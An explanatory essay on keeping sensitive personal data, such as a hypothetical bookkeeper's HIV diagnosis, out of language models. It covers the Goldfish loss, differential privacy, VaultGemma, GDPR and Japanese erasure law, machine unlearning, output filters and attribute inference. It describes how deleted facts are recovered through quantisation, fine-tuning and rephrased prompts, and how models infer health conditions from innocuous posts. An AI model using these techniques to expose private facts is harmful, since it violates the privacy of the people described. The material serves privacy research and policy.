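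The gaps must fall in the same places in every copy, or the model would learn from one copy what it missed in another. Hans and colleagues therefore used a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns text into a seemingly random number. They decided whether to skip each token by applying the function to the 13 tokens before it, so the same 13 tokens always lead to the same decision.

As an extreme test, the researchers first trained a model with seven billion weights for 100 passes over the same 100 Wikipedia articles. With the ordinary loss, the model memorised 84 of the articles word for word. With the Goldfish loss, which skipped one token in four, it memorised none. They also trained a smaller model on 20 billion tokens of text in which 2,000 Wikipedia passages appeared 50 times each. When the loss skipped a quarter or a third of the tokens, the model copied the passages little more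 than a model that had never seen them did.

The Goldfish models did about as well as ordinary models on standard tests, although a developer that skips a quarter of the tokens needs a third more text to get the same amount of training signal. Skipping fewer tokens may be enough to limit memorisation of long passages. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) skipped only 2% of tokens in models with up to eight billion weights. After 128 exposures, the largest ordinary model reproduced most test passages almost completely, with overlap scores above 0.95 out of 1, while the Goldfish models stayed below 0.4. The Swiss model Apertus used the Goldfish loss in pretraining.

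The method is much weaker for someone in Novak's position, as an example from Hans and colleagues shows. Suppose a model gives each memorised token a probability of 0.999 and guesses each skipped token correctly with a probability of 0.95. If training skipped a third of the tokens, the chance of reciting 256 tokens correctly falls from 77% to 1%. The chance of reciting 16 tokens correctly falls only from 98% to 75%, and the neighbour's post is even shorter.

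Novak's main concern is whether the gap falls on "HIV". If the tokeniser treats the word as one token and training skips a quarter of all tokens, the model has a three-in-four chance of training on her diagnosis as usual. When other people retell the story in their own words, the preceding tokens differ, so each version has its own one-in-four chance of a gap at the diagnosis. The chance that five differently worded versions would all have their gap there is $(1/4)^5$, or about one in a thousand.

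Hans and colleagues also measured how closely the model's text matched the original in meaning. Their Goldfish model scored 75%, compared with 97% for the ordinary model and 5% for one that had not seen the passages. They infer that the model might still leak paraphrases. An attacker could also often tell which articles had been in the training data. When training skipped a quarter of the tokens, the best attack identified 88.5% of the training articles while wrongly flagging one in a thousand others.

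That may be acceptable for copyright, but it is a poor result for medical facts. Hans and colleagues also state that their method comes with no guarantees.

### The guarantee in differential privacy

Differential privacy does come with a guarantee. It is a mathematical limit on how much one unit of data can change the result of training. A training procedure $M$ satisfies it if

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

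for every set of results $S$ and every pair of datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one unit. The symbols mean the following:

- $M$ includes random choices, so running it twice on the same data can produce different weights. $\Pr$ is the probability over those choices.
- $D$ and $D'$ are identical except that one contains a unit of data that the other lacks. The developer decides whether a unit is a stretch of text, a document or everything about one person.
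- $S$ can be any set of trained models, such as all those that answer "HIV" when someone asks about Novak.
- $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much one unit can change the probability of such a result. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 1, so the unit makes no difference, and at $\varepsilon = 2$ the factor is about 7.4.
- $\delta$ (delta) is a small extra allowance by which the probability may exceed that limit.

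Suppose one training run in a million without the neighbour's post would, by chance, produce a model that outputs HIV as Novak's diagnosis. If the post is a single unit and $\varepsilon$ is 2, adding it can raise that probability to at most 7.4 in a million, plus $\delta$. This limit holds whatever anyone later does with the weights, including attacks nobody has invented yet, and no extraction test can provide that guarantee.

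### Clipping and noise

The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is an algorithm called DP-SGD, for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, set out a version that repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a batch of examples from the dataset at random.
2. Calculate a gradient for each example separately. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, from which the program works out how to change the weights to lower the loss on that example.
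3. Clip each gradient. If its length, calculated as for an arrow in space, exceeds a fixed limit, scale it down to the limit. No single example can then pull the weights further than the limit allows.
4. Average the clipped gradients.
5. Add random noise from a normal distribution (a bell curve) to every number in the average.
6. Update the weights with the noisy result.

For a batch of $B$ examples with gradients $g_1,\dots,g_B$ and a clipping limit $C$, the program uses

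$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + \text{noise}.$$

A gradient five times as long as the limit, for example, is divided by five.

Every update reveals a little about the data, so a program called a privacy accountant tracks the total privacy loss. It calculates the final $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ from the amount of noise, the batch size, the number of updates and the size of the dataset. Developers usually choose $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ first and have the program calculate how much noise they need.

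The noise that DP-SGD adds is large enough to hide one example's contribution. A pattern that thousands of examples share, such as a rule of grammar, is still learned because their gradients point the same way. DP-SGD needs very large batches because averaging over more examples makes the noise smaller relative to the shared pattern. The noise needed to hide one example grows little as the batch gets larger.

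Large batches require a lot of computing power, and McKenna and colleagues studied how best to use a fixed amount of it. They trained models of up to 778 million weights, of an older type that fills in missing words. For the same computing power, the best model was typically at least ten times smaller with differential privacy than without it. Extra computing power sometimes brought almost no improvement unless the developer also had more data or accepted a higher $\varepsilon$. These limits are a serious obstacle for companies whose models have hundreds of billions of weights.

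### VaultGemma

In the most ambitious test so far, Google pretrained VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights, entirely with DP-SGD (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, technical report *VaultGemma*, 2025). It used the same 13 trillion tokens of mostly English text as for the larger Gemma 2 model, after the same filtering for certain personal information. The guarantee is $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1\times10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Each of the 100,000 updates used a batch of about 518,000 sequences, or 530 million tokens.

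The team tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training data samples and checking whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even when they counted continuations that differed from the original by up to 10%. The earlier and later Gemma models in the comparison, which were trained without differential privacy, had all memorised a detectable amount.

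This result is encouraging, but Google tested only a million samples, fewer than one in ten thousand of the sequences in the dataset. Diwan, Wang and Alabi found the absence of memorisation surprising and argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that the test probably missed the sequences a model is most likely to memorise. The test was also designed to find long stretches of copied text, so it would not have detected that a model had learned Novak's diagnosis in other words.

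The loss of quality is easier to see. The table compares VaultGemma's scores, out of 100, with those of an ordinary Google model of the same size and those of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
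| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues put the gap at roughly five years of progress. It is widest for general knowledge, as one would expect, because DP-SGD treats a fact that appears in only a few documents the same way whether it concerns a minor battle or a bookkeeper's illness. The noise it adds tends to prevent the model from learning either.

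VaultGemma also makes more factual errors when it writes freely. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that, on science topics, an average of 39.5% of the facts in VaultGemma's text were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. Differentially private training might therefore make a model less likely to reveal a true diagnosis but more likely to make one up.

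VaultGemma appears to remain the largest language model pretrained with differential privacy. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software used to train it, reports that Google has also used differential privacy to fine-tune models with several billion weights. But this protects only the fine-tuning data, so the guarantee does not cover the post about Novak if the model already memorised it during ordinary pretraining.

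The VaultGemma team refined the scaling method of McKenna and colleagues and predicted their model's final loss to within 1%. A company can now estimate fairly well what a larger differentially private model would cost and how good it would be, but better estimates do not make such a model competitive with the leading commercial models.

### From a sequence to a person

VaultGemma's guarantee protects sequences, and the law protects people. The two coincide for Novak only if everything about her is in one sequence.

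If two sequences mention her, a developer can find the limit by imagining their removal one at a time. Removing the first changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, and removing the second does so again:

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{2\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D'')\in S] + (1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta,$$

where $D''$ is the dataset without either sequence. Each further sequence adds another 2 to VaultGemma's $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the factor by another 7.4.

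| Sequences that mention her | $\varepsilon$ | Largest change in probability | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 times | $1.1\times10^{-10}$ |
| 2 | 4 | 55 times | $9.2\times10^{-10}$ |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million times | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 20 | 485 million times | 0.008 |

At ten sequences the guarantee provides almost no protection, because a result with a probability of one in a million could become certain without violating it. A real model may memorise far less than this upper limit allows, but a developer can prove only the limit.

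This can happen even if Novak is not famous. The VaultGemma team drew more text from its better sources, so a document could enter the training data up to seven times, though for most sources the limit was fewer than three. Each repeat counts as a separate unit. Dividing the text into sequences can also split a document across two of them. The neighbour's post might therefore fall in the third row of the table even if nobody else had repeated it.

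Deduplication helps here, since every copy it removes lowers the effective $\varepsilon$. It cannot remove retellings in different words, however, and those count too.

A developer could instead add enough noise to protect people who appear in several sequences. To guarantee $\varepsilon = 2$ for someone who appears in up to ten sequences, it would need $\varepsilon = 0.2$ per sequence. For someone who appears in a thousand, it would need $\varepsilon = 0.002$. The extra noise would widen the already large gap in quality.

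Making the person the unit would be better. The program would treat all the text about Novak as a single example and clip its combined gradient, so that ten posts about her could not move the weights further than one could. McKenna and colleagues assume for simplicity that each person contributes one sequence, but they note that their findings also hold when people contribute several, as long as the developer measures the size of its dataset in people instead of sequences.

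This is feasible for a company that trains on its users' messages and wants to protect the senders, because it can group the messages by account. Web pages are not labelled with the people they describe. The author's username would not help, because the neighbour wrote the post and Novak is the person who needs protection from it. The developer would have to recognise her in every document, distinguish her from other people with the same name, and work out that "the bookkeeper at number 12" is also her. Any mention the developer missed would fall outside her group and weaken her guarantee.

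A page may also name several people. A report on a residents' meeting that names forty people would belong to forty groups, so limiting the influence of one group would affect the others. The developer would also have to build an index of everything on the web about each person. For Novak, that index would link her name, address and illness more neatly than any page in the crawl, and creating it would itself involve processing special-category data.

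### What a developer could argue in law

Differential privacy suits the EDPB's anonymity test in one important way, because both concern the model's weights. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) criticises DP-SGD for defending against someone who holds the weights, even though users of a deployed chatbot see only its answers. But a developer that publishes its weights needs that protection.

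A regulator would still have to decide which $\varepsilon$ makes the likelihood of extraction "insignificant", and check whether the guarantee covers each person or some other unit of data. VaultGemma's guarantee covers only individual sequences, although "differentially private with $\varepsilon = 2$" sounds like a guarantee for each person.

Even a model like VaultGemma would probably fail the strictest version of the test, because thousands of sequences mention a country's president and the noise does not stop the model from learning the name. The guarantee is more useful if regulators consider each person separately. A developer could then argue that the weights contain no health data about someone mentioned in only one sequence. The developer could make a similar argument under Japan's new exception. Deduplication and the Goldfish loss support such arguments less well, because their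 main results concern copied wording.

None of these methods helps a developer comply with the ban on collecting the data. The crawler has already saved the page by the time DP-SGD clips the gradient of the neighbour's sentence, and calculating that gradient is a further act of processing under the GDPR. The PPC instructed OpenAI to deal with any sensitive information it discovers, and to do so before it creates a training dataset, so noise added during training would come too late to satisfy that instruction.

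If a regulator accepted a model's weights as anonymous, the main legal benefit would be to companies that use the model after training. The developer would still have to justify the crawl, the stored dataset and the training itself.

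## Can sensitive data be deleted from a trained model?

Suppose Hana Novak learns about the neighbour's post only after a developer has trained on it. A friend shows her that a chatbot completes her name and address with "HIV", and she asks the developer to delete her diagnosis. The developer can easily remove the post from its stored dataset once she has pointed to it, but undoing the post's effect on the model's weights is much harder, and the law is unclear about how far the developer has to go.

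### Which legal demands reach the weights

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased on certain grounds, two of which fit Novak's case. One is that the company processed her data unlawfully. The other is that it relied on legitimate interests, she objected, and it has no overriding reason to continue. The article makes exceptions for purposes such as freedom of expression and legal claims, but none for data that are hard to remove.

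France's data protection authority, the CNIL, applies the right to datasets and, in many cases, to models. Its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) gives an example very close to Novak's situation. Someone tells a developer that its training data contain sensitive facts about them that no exception covers, and can then require the developer to delete those facts from the dataset. The guidance also extends people's rights to any model that is not anonymous, and the CNIL thinks large language models trained on public sources are generally not anonymous.

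For models, however, the CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the risk of disclosure against the cost of removing them. It reasons that erasure mostly follows from the right to object, which does involve balancing. This reasoning makes sense for data that a company may lawfully use until somebody objects. It fits Novak's case less well, because her main complaint is that the developer never had an exception allowing it to process her diagnosis, and Article 17 has no balancing test for data that a company processed unlawfully.

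Regulators can also act without a complaint under Article 58. According to the EDPB, an authority may order a developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset or, if that is impossible, the whole dataset, the model or both. The authority must consider the risk to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. It may also consider that the developer could retrain the model instead. A single diagnosis that the filters missed among trillions of tokens would hardly justify erasing a model, but an authority might order it if the developer had not tried to filter the data.

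If other companies have received the data, Article 19 requires the developer to tell them about the erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A developer that has published its weights may not know who has them.

In Japan, Novak would rely on Article 35 of the APPI. In Japanese Law Translation's English text, the article lets a person ask a business to delete or stop using data that the business obtained in breach of Article 20, or whose handling is likely to harm the person's rights and interests. The business must comply as far as necessary, unless this would be costly or difficult and it takes other measures to protect the person. If it refuses, it must tell Novak and try to explain why. She can sue once it has refused or two weeks have passed since her request.

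Article 35 covers only "personal data the business holds". The Japanese definition requires a searchable database, and neither raw web text nor weights clearly qualify. A developer that indexed its training text by name to answer deletion requests might bring the dataset within Article 35. If weights were covered, the allowance for costly or difficult deletions would probably apply to almost every request.

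### Finding the diagnosis first

A developer has to know what its model contains about Novak before it can remove anything. Search engines don't have this problem, because each delisting request names the web address to remove. Staufer reports that Google receives about 47,000 of these requests a month, 84% of them from private individuals. Unlearning methods also start from a list of text to forget, but someone has to supply it.

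The CNIL accepts that developers usually cannot find everything a model has memorised about one person, but they must let people provide more information that would help. Novak could send the forum page's address or the prompts that produced her diagnosis. A developer that still has its training data could search it for information about her, then test whether the model reproduces what it found. If the tests are inconclusive, the CNIL recommends that the developer tell her it cannot rule out memorisation.

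Even the dataset can be hard to search. CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024) required developers who scrape the web to keep the address of every page they used. The 2026 guidance treats this as one option among several. Statistical tests of whether a text was in the training data are a poor substitute for a search. Staufer cites studies in which current tests did barely better than chance, especially on short texts.

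All this work involves handling the diagnosis again. Novak has to repeat it to the developer, whose staff then type it into prompts and compare the answers. Her explicit consent can cover this handling, and the CNIL forbids the developer from using the extra information for anything but her request.

A developer that wants to act before anyone complains has no such consent. It would have to ask the model about the health of many named people, save the answers and compare them with the training text. This would produce a list of who has which illness. No existing exception in Article 9 was clearly written for this kind of check. The EU's proposed exception for AI development would probably cover it, because it requires developers to remove the sensitive data they find.

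### Retraining without the post

The surest way to remove a text's influence is to delete it from the dataset and train the model again from the beginning. Researchers measure other methods against this one. An unlearning procedure is *exact* if it produces any given result with the same probability as retraining would:

$$\Pr[U(M(D),D,F)\in S]=\Pr[M(D\setminus F)\in S].$$

Here $M$ is the training procedure, $D$ is the dataset, $F$ is the text to forget, and $D\setminus F$ is the dataset without that text. The unlearning procedure $U$ starts from the finished model, and $S$ is any set of possible models. Because training includes random choices, a regulator cannot confirm exact unlearning by inspecting the weights and has to check how the developer produced them.

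*SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 works, also gives a looser definition. It lets the two probabilities differ by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon}$ plus a small allowance, in either direction. Differential privacy sets the same kind of limit, so a differentially private model satisfies this definition for one unit of data before anyone asks for a deletion.

Both definitions concern specific texts, but Novak wants to keep her illness private wherever it is mentioned. If the developer deletes the neighbour's post but misses a gossip site's version of the story, even a model retrained perfectly without the post can still output her diagnosis.

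Retraining is also expensive. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, like the version of Llama 3 mentioned earlier, that gives

$$6\times(70\times10^{9})\times(15\times10^{12})=6.3\times10^{24}$$

operations. If 10,000 chips each complete $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second, the job takes about 18 days. At an assumed price of two dollars per chip per hour, it costs nearly nine million dollars, and the developer then has to repeat the fine-tuning and safety tests.

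No company will retrain its model for each request. In its 2024 text, the CNIL suggested collecting requests and retraining periodically, noting that the GDPR lets companies extend the one-month deadline for answering by two months in complex cases. Developers would then give customers the updated model and, if necessary, require them by contract to use it. Companies that often release new models could leave out the deleted texts each time at little extra cost, but Novak would have to wait, and the old model would have to be withdrawn.

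*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) describes a scheme called SISA that reduces the computation needed for exact unlearning. The developer divides the dataset into separate parts, called shards, trains a model on each, and combines the models' predictions. Novak's post can affect only the model trained on its shard, so with 20 shards the developer retrains one model and avoids 95% of the computation. The developer can save more by storing copies of each model during training and restarting from the last copy made before training reached the post.

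The saving shrinks if a story has spread. When $k$ documents fall at random among $s$ shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is

$$s\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{s}\right)^{k}\right).$$

Deleting ten retellings of Novak's story would affect about eight of the 20 shards. A hundred requests from different people, each about one document, would affect nearly all 20 shards.

The bigger objection to SISA is the quality of the resulting system. A leading language model is a single set of weights trained on the entire dataset, and much of its ability comes from that scale. Under SISA, each of the 20 models would learn from only a twentieth of the text, and combining their predictions would not produce skills that none of them had learned. The developer would also have to run all 20 models to generate each token.

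### Adjusting the finished weights

Approximate methods avoid retraining by changing the existing weights. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training. It adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the neighbour's sentence, so that "HIV" becomes less probable after Novak's name and address. But the loss, $-\log p$, grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so the program keeps changing the weights long after the diagnosis has become improbable, and the model may start to produce nonsense.

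Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, adds a brake. It adapts a technique that trains a model to prefer good answers to bad ones, but uses only the bad answers. Its loss is

$$\text{loss}=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right),\qquad r=\frac{p_{\text{now}}}{p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p_{\text{before}}$ is the probability that the original model gave the unwanted text, $p_{\text{now}}$ is its current probability, and $\beta$ is a setting that the developer chooses. The push on the weights is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. This factor is 1 at the start. If $\beta$ is 1, it has fallen to about 0.02 by the time the text is a hundred times less probable than before, so the method does less and less damage as it succeeds. Researchers usually combine it with ordinary training on text that the model should retain.

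Another group of methods targets the values that a model calculates between reading a prompt and choosing a token. These methods train the model to produce scrambled values for text about the unwanted subject and roughly the same values as before for other text.

Direct editing is even more selective. Researchers identify the weights that contribute most to recalling a particular fact, then alter or disable them. This seems well suited to removing a single diagnosis, although an edit that replaced "HIV" with "diabetes" would only give the model a false statement about Novak's health.

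*Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs* (Boutet and Magnana, 2025) is the closest experiment to medical deletion. It considers a hospital that has fine-tuned a model on patients' records and wants to share it. The proposed system, SANI, randomly resets half of the neurons in the model's last layer, which Boutet and Magnana expect to disrupt memory of fine detail. SANI then repairs the model by retraining it on the same data, but without training it to predict blacklisted terms. They tested this on two small models, with 110 and 124 million weights, using 928 hospital discharge summaries. The number of blacklisted terms that the models reproduced fell sharply after one pass through the data.

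That result is useful to the hospital, which knows what its records contain. Choosing a blacklist is harder for Novak's developer, because SANI still uses blacklisted words as context for predicting other words. If the list contained only Novak's name, the repair stage could train the model to predict "HIV" after it again. Adding "HIV" to the list would prevent this, but the repair stage would then not train the model to predict a word it needs for answering medical questions.

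### Forgotten facts that come back

Researchers at first judged unlearning mainly by a model's answers immediately after the process. *TOFU*, a 2024 benchmark by Maini and colleagues, contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, make it unlearn some, and compare it with a model that never trained on those. *TOFU* found that none of the basic methods it tested unlearned effectively. *MUSE*, by Shi and colleagues in the same year, used news articles and Harry Potter books and added harder tests, such as handling repeated unlearning requests. Most of the eight methods it tested reduced memorisation to some extent, but they often damaged the model's general abilities.

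Later experiments changed the model after unlearning, and much of the missing information returned. The simplest change is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. A four-bit weight can take only 16 values. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) explains that quantisation can undo unlearning when the old and new weights round to the same value. For example, if the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, both round to 0.3.

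Unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities change its weights very little, so they are particularly vulnerable to quantisation, which rounds the weights to lower precision. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) found that models treated with such methods retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after four-bit quantisation.

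This matters because people quantise published models every day, usually to run them on cheaper computers rather than to attack them. Someone could download a model from which the developer had "deleted" Novak's diagnosis, compress it to fit on a laptop, and unintentionally restore the diagnosis. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) notes that this requires no clever prompts or further training on the forgotten text.

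Further training can have the same effect. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first set. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on information learned in pretraining, so most of that information must still have been in the weights. A company that bought the model and fine-tuned it for its own purposes might reverse a deletion without knowing one had been made.

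Rewording a question sometimes recovers deleted information too. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, edited individual facts out of GPT-J and then tried to recover them. Some of their attacks rephrased the question, and others read traces of the answer from the model's internal values. The attacks recovered a deleted fact up to 38% of the time when allowed a short list of guesses.

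Zhang and colleagues call this kind of forgetting "shallow" because it holds only for the exact weights the developer tested. They recommend checking nearby weights as well. In their demonstration with a small image classifier, a recovery attack made models unlearned by gradient ascent behave quite differently from a retrained one. This result does not show how often private diagnoses would return in a language model, but the recommendation applies there just as well.

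Recovery tests can be misleading. If researchers retrain a model on Novak's diagnosis and the model then names it, they may have just taught it the answer. Quantisation can also change a model's answers on every subject. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a testing scheme for models that handle images as well as text, therefore keeps the facts used for retraining separate from those used for testing. It counts improved answers after quantisation as recovery only if answers about comparable facts outside the forgotten set don't change similarly.

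When a model's weights are published, the EDPB's anonymity test surely covers quantisation as a means of extracting personal data, and it probably covers ordinary fine-tuning too. A developer that keeps its weights private is in a better position, because it can test the exact version that customers use and prevent them from altering it.

### More durable unlearning

Newer methods are designed to address these failures. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) attributes the problem to forgetting that depends on very precise weight values. Its method searches for weight values that can change slightly with little effect. The paper reports substantially more durable forgetting on *MUSE*, while the model's general ability stays similar.

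*Fast Unlearning at Scale* reports scores for its own method, MASC, on the same benchmark. Lower scores mean that the model reproduces less of the material it was meant to forget.

| Test of the forgotten material | Full precision | After four-bit quantisation |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting news articles | 1.10 | 5.79 |
| Answering questions about the news | 19.37 | 28.80 |
| Reciting books | 0.90 | 0.87 |
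| Answering questions about the books | 30.90 | 25.48 |

The method continues to work well on the books, and the model still rarely recites the news articles. But its score on questions about the news rises by about half. A model that never saw the articles could answer some questions correctly, since it could know part of their content from elsewhere. The increase is more worrying, because Novak needs the model not to reveal the fact in any wording.

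*RepSelect* (2026) reports stronger results on knowledge about dangerous biology, using an eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. Quantisation, or further training on harmless text, raised the probability of the forgotten answers by at most 0.1 points. The harmless text included ordinary biology from the web, so the test fairly imitates what a customer might do. Against every method compared, further training on documents about the forgotten subject was at least as strong an attack as quantisation or training on harmless text.

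These newer results are progress, and the failures of 2024 and 2025 may not be permanent. But none of them involves deleting a private fact that a large model learned from a few web pages.

Unlearning can also damage related knowledge. The weights that help a model complete Novak's sentence also help it discuss HIV and answer questions about other people called Novak. Making the diagnosis improbable for her may make the model vaguer about both. *RepSelect* kept its lead at every tested limit on how far the model could drift on Wikipedia text, and it also included checks of general knowledge. But scores on a general test would barely change if the model became worse at describing a dozen other Hana Novaks. A developer would have to test such related facts separately for each deletion request.

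Small losses can also add up. A developer that received one per cent of Google's delisting requests would get 470 a month. *MUSE* found that the methods available in 2024 worked poorly for repeated requests, which is another reason to batch requests and retrain periodically.

### Removal and suppression as separate goals

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper et al., 2024) argues, more fundamentally, that lawyers and policymakers expect unlearning to do two different jobs: removing information from a model, and preventing the model from producing certain outputs. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. A model retrained without any picture of Spider-Man might still draw something very similar by combining what it learned from other pictures or following a detailed description in the prompt. Conversely, a chatbot may never show a picture of Spider-Man even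 though the underlying model could generate one. The paper concludes that unlearning is not a general solution to legal problems with generative AI.

The argument is convincing for characters, artistic styles and dangerous skills, which a model can reconstruct from related material, but less so for an arbitrary fact about a private person. Nothing in the rest of the web implies that a particular bookkeeper has HIV. If the developer deleted every text that stated or implied it and retrained, the new model could name her illness only by guessing or by reading it in a prompt or a search result. Article 17 requires the developer to erase Novak's data, not to guarantee that nobody will ever get a chatbot to write that she has HIV.

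The criticism does apply to approximate methods that a company presents as erasure. If quantisation brings back the diagnosis, the company has removed little and has only suppressed an output under one set of conditions. *Memory Undone* (Makovska and Fletcher, 2026) describes the same mismatch in terms of data management. Erasing a row or a file is a definite operation that someone can log and check, but traces of the data may persist in the correlations that a model learned from them. A developer that tells Novak it has "deleted" her data should therefore explain whether it has changed the training data, the model or both, as the CNIL recommends.

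### Blocking the answer

Output suppression stops the system from stating a sensitive fact without removing it from the weights. A developer can fine-tune the model to refuse, add an instruction that the model reads before each conversation, or run a separate filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. The filter can be as simple as a list of forbidden names.

ChatGPT had a list of names it was blocked from writing. In late 2024, users noticed that it stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write one of them, such as "David Mayer". OpenAI lifted the block on that name, saying that one of its tools had flagged it by mistake, but several other names stayed blocked.

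As the episode shows, a name block affects everyone who shares the name and prevents harmless answers as well as harmful ones. If Novak's name were blocked, ChatGPT could not help her draft a letter that mentioned it, and a neighbour who saw the error might wonder what the company was hiding. A simple filter may also miss a misspelling, a translation, or a question about "the bookkeeper at number 12".

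A narrower filter could block answers that connect Novak with an illness. The developer would need to keep a record linking her name to her health, and a list of such records would itself be sensitive. The developer could store hashes instead of readable text, but these would match only fixed wordings.

The developer could avoid the list by using a general rule, such as having the system decline to discuss the health of anyone who is not a public figure unless the user has supplied the information. According to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, the French authority prefers such rules to blacklists. They also protect people who never find out that they are in the training data. The filter has to tell public figures from private people, which is easier for a president than for a former local councillor. If it refuses in doubtful cases, it can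 misclassify someone without exposing their diagnosis.

It is doubtful that blocking satisfies Article 17. A developer can argue that information nobody can access is effectively erased, and Makovska and Fletcher's definition of erasure does include disabling access to data. PPC Land reports that the CNIL accepts robust filters where retraining would be disproportionate, which partly supports this view. Accepting filters in such cases is a reasonable compromise for a company that never releases its weights.

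But if the weights contain Novak's diagnosis, the company still stores it after adding a filter. The diagnosis may be exposed if the company changes the filter or someone steals the weights. The EDPB lists output filters and attempts at unlearning among the safeguards that can help a company justify relying on legitimate interests, but it warns against confusing them with measures the GDPR requires anyway. On a straightforward reading of Article 17, then, blocking the answer reduces the harm, but the company must still erase the diagnosis. A developer that has published its weights cannot rely even on a filter.

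Japanese law is more flexible because Article 35 expressly allows other protective measures where deletion is costly or difficult. A well-tested block on Novak's diagnosis seems to be such a measure.

The proposed EU exception would also explicitly accept suppression, though the Council's version seems to allow it in fewer cases than the Commission's. Under the exception, Novak could no longer seek erasure by arguing that the developer had processed her diagnosis unlawfully just because no exception covered it. She could still object under Article 21, and the developer would then need compelling reasons to continue. The cost of retraining might be such a reason if the block worked and the weights stayed on the developer's own servers. Until the proposal becomes law, a developer that only blocks the answer relies on the CNIL's view of proportionality, which other authorities and the EU's Court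 of Justice can reject.

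## Sensitive facts that a model infers or invents

Suppose a developer has removed every statement about Hana Novak's health from its training data. Its chatbot may still say that she has HIV. It could infer this by combining harmless remarks she has posted online, or make it up. Filters and unlearning do not solve either problem, because the training data contains no statement of the illness to remove.

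### How ordinary remarks add up

For *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues read 520 Reddit profiles and recorded what they could tell about each user's age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. They then gave the comments to nine language models. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the researchers' labels. In one of the paper's made-up examples, a model can infer from a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn" that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns. After a commercial tool had deleted the place names it could find, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, compared with 86% before.

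None of these eight attributes is on Article 9's list, and the researchers assigned the labels by their own judgment, without confirmation from the users. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a trait that is on the list. They chose about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments were popular in either a conservative or a Democratic forum, and had GPT-4o infer each user's party from what they wrote elsewhere about other subjects. Using comments from a single forum, the model had an F1 score of 0.61, where random guessing would score 0.50. Combining its most confident guesses about each user raised the score to 0.80. The improvement shows that several weak clues together can support a more accurate inference, though choosing between two parties for committed American partisans is easier than working out an average person's politics.

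The same can happen with an illness. Suppose the neighbour never wrote about Novak, and that one adult in 500 where she lives has HIV. Before anyone reads anything about her, the odds that she has it are 1 to 499. She has left three remarks on different websites:

- She asks which bus stops at a certain hospital building, where she has an appointment every three months. The building houses the infectious-diseases clinic. Assume that people with HIV are 50 times as likely as others to write this.
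- She asks whether calcium tablets interfere with a medicine she takes every day. Assume a factor of 5.
- She asks which countries require blood tests for a long-stay visa. Assume a factor of 20.

If the clues are independent, the factors multiply:

$$\frac{1}{499}\times 50\times 5\times 20\approx 10.$$

The odds are now about 10 to 1, a probability of 91%, although she has never mentioned HIV. If each clue had a factor of only 5, the probability would be 20%, but a chatbot might state the same conclusion just as confidently.

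A model can also learn implied traits in training. In early experiments for Hubble, Wei and colleagues found that even small models trained on chat histories indirectly leaked the speakers' traits. A chatbot that searches the web doesn't need to have trained on Novak's three remarks, because it can fetch them while answering.

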